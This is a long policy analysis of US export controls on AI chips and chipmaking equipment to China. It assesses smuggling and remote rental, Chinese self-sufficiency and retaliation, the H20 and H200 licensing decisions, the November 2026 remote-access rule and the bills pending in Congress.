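The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate on 3 December that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He did not say how many chips it had received, so nobody outside the companies and the investigation knows how much compute the controls failed to stop.

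Until November 2026 Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in foreign data centres. On 16 November BIS issued a rule that prohibits them from renting large quantities of the chips they may not buy. China's Ministry of Commerce said the next day that it firmly opposed the rule and that the rule disrupted normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise the American advantage in compute in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. On that estimate, China gets about half its compute through these routes.

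Stockpiling makes the controls' effects harder to date. A Chinese factory that bought two years' worth of spare machines before a ban will show little effect for two years. Companies began preparing well before 2022. According to Allen, the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time on replacing American technology in 2019, when no significant American controls applied to the company. The April 2018 ban on ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, had prompted this work.

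The small gap between Chinese and American models is therefore ambiguous evidence about how much chips matter. If Chinese companies kept up by using smuggled and rented chips, chips are as important as Sullivan thought, and the United States should have enforced its rules better. If they kept up through better methods, a lead in chips matters less than he thought, and better enforcement would achieve little. Both have happened, and nobody can say which mattered more without a count of the smuggled and rented chips.

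### What would have happened without the controls

Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing China today with a China that could have bought any chip or machine it liked. Allen told the senators that without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips would possibly, "perhaps even likely", have been in China. He also said that before October 2022 American equipment makers had sometimes done research on advanced processes for Chinese clients, which they would presumably have continued. His judgement is plausible because Chinese companies had the money and said publicly that they wanted the chips, but it is still one expert's judgement.

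Estimates of what China would gain from a relaxation are more precise. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calculated that exporting as many H200s as the US government allowed would raise China's processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected level for 2026. With 280,000 of the chips, DeepSeek would have as much compute as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had in its Colossus 2 data centre in March. These are upper bounds, since the Chinese government has been discouraging companies from depending on American chips, but they are still good evidence that the controls were keeping a great deal of compute out of China.

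One could instead compare industries with and without controls. Allen cites a 2024 analysis by Bernstein Research, which found that China was likely to beat the targets it set in 2015 for self-sufficiency in designing and manufacturing chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. The complexity of the technology and its market predicted China's progress better than the strictness of US controls did. This is evidence against the claim that controls always speed up Chinese industry, and also against the claim that they are the main reason it has been held back. Allen says the controls did reverse Chinese progress in NAND memory and smartphone chip design, though the setbacks may be temporary.

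By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed model on 3 December, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi. Yet Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford. The comparison is imperfect because the American companies with the strongest models do not release their weights, but it suggests that a developer's lag depends on much besides access to chips.

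The controls almost certainly left China with fewer and worse chips than it would otherwise have had. There is much less evidence that the controls put China's AI models more than a few months further behind.

### Lost sales and lost research

William Reinsch, who had run the Commerce Department's export controls under President Bill Clinton, objected to Sullivan's speech within days. In his CSIS column *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag*, he wrote that Sullivan had not acknowledged what the policy might cost technology companies that relied on export revenue. The government had long tried to control fewer items more strictly. Reinsch thought that abandoning that approach could take the country back to the Cold War and do the most harm to the companies it was counting on for future inventions. He added that the Commerce Department had so far been cautious.

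On the day of the speech, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) also warned that limits on older chipmaking equipment would hurt American companies and do little to stop Chinese ones from innovating. It recommended that the United States focus on advancing the state of the art.

The following month, Alan Estevez told CNAS how the government weighed such costs. "We do not balance trade with national security," he said, adding that his superiors would support him in acting on a threat regardless of the impact. On the same principle, he told Jon Bateman, who had asked about proportionality, that national security would override any harm to China's wider economy. He said that, as the Pentagon's former second-ranking weapons buyer, he was averse to letting an adversary use American technology. He also argued that BIS had kept the damage small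 by restricting only the most advanced chips. China could still make chips for car airbags, and he wanted it to, because General Motors needed them.

His answer is better than it sounds, because a narrow rule can be proportionate even if the official who wrote it never weighed the costs. But it works only while the rule stays narrow, because an official who always sees a larger lead as a benefit and ignores lost trade will approve every new restriction that is likely to work.

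Evidence on the cost to American companies is incomplete. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that Triolo cited estimated that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value after the government restricted their Chinese customers. But share prices reflect investors' fears as well as actual losses, and the study covered restrictions on many kinds of Chinese companies. In April 2025, Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion after the Trump administration restricted the H20. This was about 4 percent of its revenue in the previous financial year, a substantial loss but not enough to threaten its research.

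Equipment makers may have more reason to complain, because foreign rivals can take their customers. A CSIS study from November 2024, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), found that foreign toolmakers had won Chinese business from American ones. It recommended limiting further unilateral US controls and offering allies incentives to join in. *Back & Forth 5*, part of a CSIS debate series, accepts that controls cost American companies sales but argues that the companies' position relative to competitors matters more. If every supplier has to stop selling to China, none gains on the others.

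Allen adds that the controls shifted demand for advanced machines more than they reduced it. The world needs a certain number of advanced chips, and if Chinese factories cannot make them, factories in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States will buy the machines and make the chips instead. He quotes Roger Dassen of ASML, who told investors in July 2024 that the company's forecasts depended on world demand for wafers, wherever the factories were. China meanwhile bought more equipment for older chips. Dassen later warned that restrictions would help Chinese competitors, which is consistent with his earlier statement because ASML can keep its total sales for some years while a Chinese company learns to make competing machines.

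Allen also uses an analogy to answer the claim that American companies need Chinese revenue for research. If the United States sold China nuclear submarines, he says, American shipyards would earn more and China would in theory have less reason to build its own, but China would obviously copy the submarines and keep subsidising its shipyards. The analogy shows that revenue is not always worth the technology a rival gains. It exaggerates, however, because submarine builders depend on government orders, while chip companies pay for research with sales to millions of customers, and copying a chip is much harder than buying one.

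### China's drive for self-sufficiency

Critics also say the controls have strengthened the industry they were meant to hold back. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, accepts that the controls caused China difficulties but argues that they sped up its drive for self-sufficiency and helped rival AI companies. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes how this happened. The Chinese government invested heavily and told public bodies to buy Chinese, and companies that feared losing their foreign suppliers had their own reasons to switch.

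The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD 2025) gives the usual reply that China's effort to build its own chip industry dates from 2014. Some date the effort earlier and still blame American controls. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* says the limits of the early 2000s, when officials spoke of keeping China "two generations behind", made the Chinese try harder to build their own industry. If so, a sliding scale provokes the same reaction, and the objection applies more to controls in general than to Sullivan's aim.

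Allen concedes that the controls, from ZTE onwards, made the Chinese government and companies more determined. Pony Ma, the chairman of Tencent, said in May 2018 that the ZTE case had shown that China could not compete without its own chips and operating systems. A Tsinghua University report that year said, "No chip, no AI". But Allen distinguishes wanting to replace foreign machines from being able to. According to Khalid, China met 13.6 percent of its need for chipmaking equipment in 2024. GAO found in 2008 that Chinese factories were buying about 97 percent of theirs from abroad. If the figures are comparable, China has made progress but still depends on foreign suppliers for most of its machines.

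Chinese analysts see an opportunity in chips for running AI models, which is less demanding than training them. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the Global Times that a long halt in shipments of Nvidia's H200 could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Xiang named the most advanced lithography machines as the remaining bottleneck. The Global Times is a state newspaper with reason to play up domestic progress, which makes its sources' agreement on this weakness notable.

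Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 show how much the US lead in compute depends on Chinese chip production. In one, the Trump administration lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers, while in the other it enforces strict controls. The table shows the ratio of the compute the United States would have to the compute Chinese firms could use.

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
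|---|---|---|
| Regulated access to American compute | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls give the larger lead in both columns. But if the critics are right that strict controls cause Chinese production to grow quickly when it would otherwise have grown slowly, the United States would end up with a ratio of 5 under either policy, and would have given up years of Chinese revenue without gaining a larger lead. Allen would answer that China is already trying as hard as it can to increase production. The evidence so far supports him on equipment, but less clearly on AI chips, where a ban on Nvidia gives Huawei customers it would have struggled to win.

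### Allies and Chinese retaliation

Reinsch doubted whether American allies, who had united against Russia in a crisis, would support a long campaign against China. The Netherlands and Japan partly joined, which is more than he expected, and have since disagreed with Washington about how much further to go. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argue that the United States still has to win over its partners to keep important equipment from China.

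The controls have also hurt countries that make few advanced chips. In Malaysia, where the data centre industry is booming, bankers said in November 2026 that about half of all financing deals for new data centres had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Three days later, BIS began requiring licences to send AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Honest Malaysian companies lose business along with the smugglers, whom defenders of the controls can fairly blame for the restrictions. Each country added to the list also gives another government a reason to want an alternative to American chips.

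China has retaliated mainly by restricting mineral exports. In 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying Micron's chips and began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS added its new equipment controls, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals that go into magnets, motors and weapons. The following month China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

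Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, says China's rare-earth controls "spooked" the Trump administration into a détente over technology. He fears the administration is giving up a long-term advantage for short-term stability. If he is right, China's retaliation has both hurt the United States and made its government accept a smaller lead. Supporters of the chip controls can rightly reply that China was building up this leverage anyway and also used it in tariff disputes, but seeking as large a lead as possible gives China more occasions to use it.

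### Where the controls would stop

Lee Branstetter, an economist, pointed out in *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World* (2024) that most sanctions are meant to change a government's behaviour, while the chip controls are meant to hold back China's capabilities. A government can lift an ordinary sanction once the other side gives way, but no change in China's behaviour would reduce what its engineers are able to build. Estevez nevertheless spoke as if the controls were ordinary sanctions when he told CNAS that his review of China policy would be done "when the Chinese change their behavior".

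The controls have kept spreading. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* traces them from chips to chipmaking equipment, then to rented compute and, in 2026, to foreigners' use of Anthropic's most advanced AI models. Most of these steps closed a gap left by an earlier one. Each was therefore reasonable if the one before it was, which is why critics worry about where the process will end.

Supporters might answer that laws against spying have no stopping point either, and that a government can review each measure on its merits. Congress may also set time limits. The AI Overwatch Act, which McGuire expected to pass by the end of 2026, would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, for at least 18 months. A deadline makes officials reconsider a measure, but they would still need some idea of how large a lead is enough. CSIS warned in its study of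 the compute gap that without well-defined measures of success, commentators alternately praise and vilify the controls.

### Delay and lasting leadership

In a September 2026 CSIS report, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Charles Wessner concluded that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He wants the government to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment at home. In a 2025 CSIS report, *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, he and two colleagues wrote that keeping the most advanced chip technology from China makes sense for national security.

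Allen and McGuire disagree with him less than one might expect. Allen told the senators that the government had carried out its strategy badly but that the controls had contributed significantly to American leadership in AI. In *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire called controls on chipmaking equipment the United States' most decisive leverage in its technological competition with China. Neither claims that the controls would keep China behind forever. Castro, who thinks the policy is backfiring, also wants the existing rules enforced. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (2026), he recommends targeted enforcement and warns that sweeping new restrictions could benefit Chinese competitors.

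They disagree about how much a delay is worth. According to Rhodium Group, that depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If models can soon design their successors without human help, the first country to reach that point might gain a permanent lead, and a delay of even a few months could determine which country gets there first. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think something like this. Some of them add that the United States can risk slowing its own development for safety only if China slows down too. If self-improvement instead brings gradual gains, as Jensen Huang and others expect, a delay of a few months gains only that much time, and the United States would do better to keep Chinese customers dependent on its chips.

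Nobody can settle that from the record since 2022. The record does support Wessner on one practical point, because China retaliated most effectively through minerals that the United States had neglected to produce for itself. Wessner testified to Congress in 2026 that rare earths particularly need sustained public investment.

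## Whether selling China older chips restores the sliding scale

Since July 2025 the Trump administration has let Nvidia sell AI chips to China that are worse than the company's best. This resembles the practice GAO described in 2002 of letting China buy technology about two generations old. But a sliding scale also requires officials to raise the limit as better chips appear, so a single sale of an older chip is not enough.

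### The H20, restricted and then allowed

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence until 9 April 2025, when the US government told the company it needed one. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. The government said it was worried that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

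The H20 calculates at less than half the speed of the A100 from 2020, but its memory is faster than the H100's. When a language model writes an answer, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory again for each word or part of a word, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. The H20 was therefore poor at training models but good at running them. BIS's score counts only calculation, so it did not reflect the chip's main strength, its memory speed.

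In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20, and in August Trump said the company would give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

The limits had not changed, even though Lutnick's ranking sounds like a sliding scale. The administration had banned a chip that was legal under the 2023 rules and then reversed that decision. But the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

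### The H200 and the policy of January 2026

The next decision did move the limit. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. He excluded Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and the Rubin chips due to follow it. In a statement quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, he said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers.

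The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. A seller still needs a licence for any chip that scores 4,800 or more, as in 2022. But BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score less than 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. In 2002, GAO found a similar arrangement, in which officials left the published threshold unchanged but moved the actual limit through their licensing decisions.

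BIS again seems to have drawn its limits around existing products. The MI325X only just qualifies, with a score of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same score as the H100, 15,824, but more and faster memory.

A seller has to meet several conditions before BIS will consider an application case by case:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
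- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau do not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The exports neither delay American orders nor take up factory capacity needed for them.
- An independent American laboratory tests samples from every shipment in the United States.
- The buyer screens its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

The testing condition also helps the government collect its money. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the government can charge a tariff when they enter the United States for testing on their way to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes this route, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export policy. Unlike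 officials in 2001, those who approve a sale now also raise revenue.

### How far behind the chips were

The table compares each chip with Nvidia's B200 at the time of the decision to allow it. The percentages are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds. An improved Blackwell chip, the B300, was on sale by December 2025, but it is no faster than the B200 on 16-bit numbers.

| Measure | H20 (July 2025) | H200 (December 2025) |
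|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers, as a share of the B200's | 7% | 44% |
| Memory speed, as a share of the B200's | 50% | 60% |
| Time since Nvidia first sold a chip that calculated faster | About 5 years | About 1 year |
| Time since Nvidia first sold a chip with faster memory | About 1 year | About 1 year |

Within five months, the best chip China could buy went from the H20, with a fifteenth of the B200's computing speed, to the H200, with almost half. Memory improved only a little, because the H20's was already good. An official who wanted to keep China from training large models therefore had much more reason to object to the H200 than to the H20, while one who worried about the cost of running models might have objected to both.

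The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell in Nvidia's product line. The manufacturing gap is smaller, because TSMC makes both with versions of the same 5-nanometre technology. Under the old practice, counting generations by product, officials would have offered China the A100, which is two generations behind Blackwell and about a third as fast as the H200. The H200 would have qualified only when Rubin went on sale, which Nvidia had planned for the second half of 2026. On that schedule, Trump allowed H200 sales about a year earlier than a two-generation rule would have.

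### What the government approved and what Nvidia shipped

The first obstacle was China. Within days of Trump's announcement in December 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Yet Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

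In August, China let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent, under case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. But BIS had eased its policy only for users in China and Macau, and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere. Since the American rules count Hong Kong as part of China, Hong Kong and Macau are about the only places where the companies could keep those chips and satisfy both governments.

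On 19 November Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the export control law to publish the licensing records (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026)). Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 (Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)) within six months (CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026)). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to the list only after they had received approval.

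If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have as much computing power as about 387,000 B200s. Their total score would be about 13.9 billion points, more than 17 times the basic allowance that the Biden administration's January 2025 framework would have given most countries through 2027.

Far fewer chips reached China than the US had approved. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the prices Allen gives for leading AI chips, that would be between 40,000 and 96,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of the approved number at most. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was then running Nvidia, said the company had stopped shipping them.

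### Comparing the sales with a sliding scale

The gap between the best chip China is permitted to buy and the best chip available has narrowed. Lutnick spoke of selling Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and five months later Trump offered its second-best. BIS did not specify a gap in its January rule. It wrote that its conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Taken literally, that would allow China to nearly match the American total. Officials in 2001 wanted a larger lead than that, and Sullivan wanted a much larger one.

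The limit also doesn't rise with new products. BIS set 21,000 and 6,500 as fixed numbers, and the condition about chips already on sale excludes anything that Nvidia designs later, even if it is slower than the H200. China's quantity cap is half the number of H200s bought by American customers, so it will stop growing as they switch to newer chips. If BIS leaves the rule unchanged, the best chip that China can buy will fall further behind every year, as it would have under the 2022 limit.

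When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, Kessler justified it by saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". This is the closest any official has come to endorsing a sliding scale in writing. In January 2024, Sullivan had said that controls should evolve with technology, but he also promised to keep their standards constant, and nobody in the Biden administration proposed raising the limit.

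The January policy is therefore best described as one large step up to a new fixed limit. The limit below which a sale to China has a realistic chance of approval rose by a factor of 4.4, from 4,800 to 21,000. The speed of Nvidia's best chip on 16-bit numbers had risen by a factor of about 2.3 since the H100 of 2022. If officials had raised the limit at the same rate, it would now be about 11,000.

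A decision on Blackwell would make it clearer whether the H200 sales are part of a new sliding scale. If the administration's principle is to sell China the second-best chip, Blackwell will become eligible as soon as Rubin is on sale, and the United States will have a sliding scale with a lag of one generation instead of two. If BIS still refuses Blackwell years later, the H200 will look more like a one-off concession made in trade negotiations.

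### The argument for keeping China dependent

Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese companies will buy AI chips from somebody. If Nvidia cannot sell to them, they buy from Huawei, which spends the money on designing better chips. The Chinese companies' engineers also learn to write software for Huawei's chips instead of for Nvidia's CUDA, and engineers who have rewritten their programs once are reluctant to do it again. Huawei could then compete with Nvidia in other countries. Supporters say that selling China good chips but not the best ones prevents this, and leaves the United States with the better chips, most of the world market and a customer it can threaten to cut off.

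Huang has made the commercial part of this argument for years. According to Technopolis News, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". He has a commercial interest in selling to China, but the Chinese analyst Ma Jihua also expected that a long halt in H200 shipments would help Chinese chips. The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies still wanted American chips after three years of restrictions.

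Critics answer that the sales give China what it lacks most. Soon after Trump's announcement, Sullivan said that China's main problem was a shortage of advanced computing power and that Trump was solving it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's upper estimate is that the sales would increase China's processing power by more than 250 percent. Chris McGuire, who helped write the 2022 controls, wants Congress to write limits on the next generation of chips into law so that no administration can relax them.

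Much of the dispute depends on whether an H200 sold in China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's total supply. If the buyer would otherwise have bought from Huawei, the sale adds little to China's compute and Huawei loses revenue. But if Huawei is already selling every chip it can make, it loses no revenue and China gains the H200's full computing power. The second case fits 2026 better, because Huawei's production depends on SMIC's factories and on scarce memory. The argument for allowing sales would be stronger if Huawei could make more chips than it could sell.

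Unlike a ban, the policy also depends on China's cooperation, because a buyer becomes dependent only if it is willing to. The Chinese government has discouraged purchases of the H20, held back the H200 for seven months and then rationed it. Beijing can let in enough American chips to cover the shortage at its best AI companies while sending everyone else to Huawei. The United States would then give up part of its lead in compute and get little dependence in return. The rationing fits this strategy well, although James's headline that it was "already too late for Nvidia" may be premature given sales of $2.4 billion in a quarter.

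Selling China older chips gives the United States little leverage, because it can use China's dependence only by threatening to stop sales, and each threat gives Chinese companies another reason to switch suppliers. After Washington banned the H20 and then allowed it again within four months, Chinese buyers had good reason to look for a second supplier.

By late 2026, some policymakers in Washington felt misled by the claim that selling chips to China would hold back its own chip industry, Emily Harding of CSIS said in EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026). The complaint is partly fair, but the H200s had been arriving for only three months, too short a time to judge their effect on Huawei.

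### The remote-access rule of November 2026

While the Commerce Department was approving sales, Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy, from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this in a rule released on 16 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Anyone who knowingly supplies restricted chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to a company headquartered in China.

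BIS defines a significant amount as a total of more than 12 million points on its usual score, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s or 330 B200s would reach that. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting chips between linked buildings, as it might have under the 2022 supercomputer limit. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit had 90 days to get a licence.

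This limit on compute is fixed, so fewer chips will be needed to reach it as chips improve. BIS wrote that it wanted to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models, and it cited the dangers of weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. That is close to the reasoning of 2022. But BIS will review applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial a Chinese company faces when trying to buy a B200.

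BIS also exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose what people see on shopping sites and social media. A company such as ByteDance can therefore keep renting large numbers of chips to decide which videos to show. The exemption depends on knowing how a customer uses the chips, and Sullivan had doubted that anyone could enforce a distinction between civilian and military uses in China.

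The administration seems to have been divided over chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the term that an executive order now requires for AI.) Bureaus do not usually disclaim authorship of their own regulations, and the head of BIS had reportedly been hurrying the H200 licences along.

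John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale" to China. That is true of the B200, but it would also be true if the US always sold China its second-best chip.

Officials then gave different signals about whether controls would tighten. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that remote access "has been curtailed" (PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)). About a week later, on 29 November, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that controls would be "tightened up" if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. He also promised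 more rigorous procedures for sales of the next generation of chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026). Hassett was talking mainly about smuggling, and while stricter procedures would make new chips harder to divert, they would not rule out eventually selling some to China openly.

### Equipment and the bills before Congress

The administration has not relaxed the limits on chipmaking equipment in the same way. It suspended or softened some of them, but SMIC still cannot buy machines for advanced production, and no official has proposed selling it the second-best ones. The November rule made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. McGuire writes that the rule restored Biden-era restrictions that bar Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung, and that these restrictions had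 never been fully enforced.

Equipment policy in 2026 remained much closer to Sullivan's aim than chip policy did. The two policies can still work together as a commercial strategy. A government that wants China to depend on Nvidia has good reason to keep Chinese factories from making a substitute, so the equipment limits that Sullivan's colleagues wrote to protect a lead in compute now also protect Nvidia's market. But selling the chips gives up some of the lead that those limits were meant to secure.

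Congress may decide how much further the sales can go. Tao reports that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expected bipartisan support for chip export legislation in the next Congress. McGuire expected action before the end of 2026. He wrote on 5 December that the MATCH Act would ban sales of all ASML's immersion machines to China.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months and leave the H200 policy unchanged. Its effect on Blackwell depends on what happens after the 18 months. If the bill became law at the end of 2026 and the government allowed Blackwell sales as soon as it could, China would get the B200 in the middle of 2028, about three and a half years after American customers. In 2001, officials were aiming for a lag of three to four years, according to GAO.
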